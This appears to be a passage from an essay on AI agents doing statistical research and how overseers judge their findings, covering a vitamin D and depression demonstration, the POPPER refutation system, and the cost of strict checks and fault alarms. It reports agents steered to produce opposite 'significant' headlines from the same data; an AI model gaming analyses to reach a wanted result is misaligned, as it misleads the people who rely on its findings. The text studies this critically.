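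Their demonstration used American health data on vitamin D and depression. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and another to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods. For each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, the first agent estimated a fall of 0.045 points on a depression scale (p = 0.0006). The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points (p = 0.855).

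The two results do not contradict each other. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first agent found. The example still shows that an agent can produce a desired headline.

Fa and Culjak also want every observational claim to come with the agent's best attempt to refute it, since the attempt now takes almost no effort. The POPPER system already designs a series of such tests and combines the results as e-values, which limits false positives. In the POPPER paper's own comparison, the system matched biologists with doctoral-level training in much less time. But POPPER analyzes existing databases, so it can't remove a confounder that affects all of them.

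The case for experiments is especially strong when an agent is studying its own settings, because the agent in the example can test a setting by coin toss in a week or two, while a medical trial may take years. The experiment also needs a fixed measure and end date. Meta's users lacked these when they asked the agent to find a significant week, even though they were already running randomized trials.

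### What strict checks cost

Each additional check gives a true finding another chance to fail. If a real effect has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent checks, it has only a 41% chance of passing all four. An overseer who demands all four will miss most improvements of that size.

Delay can be more serious when the finding is a fault. Suppose a broken tool adds one error per session to the agent in the example. An alarm that treats the day's 100 sessions as independent would probably go off on the first day, but it would also go off on about two of every three normal days, so staff would soon ignore it. An alarm that correctly allows for variation between days would need about a week to reach 80% power at the 5% level, or about 16 days with a Bonferroni correction for 100 measures.

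The overseer can shorten the delay by requiring less evidence for smaller actions. A modest rise in errors is enough reason to read a few logs or pause a new setting, because both take little effort and are easy to reverse. Removing a safeguard or changing every agent in a company should require a randomized trial.

The same reasoning applies to the invented claim. If the retry setting uses no extra resources and has no obvious risks, the agent can leave it on while the trial is being planned. It should record the benefit as unknown, so that a later session doesn't read "errors fell, p = 0.0001" in its notes and build on that result.
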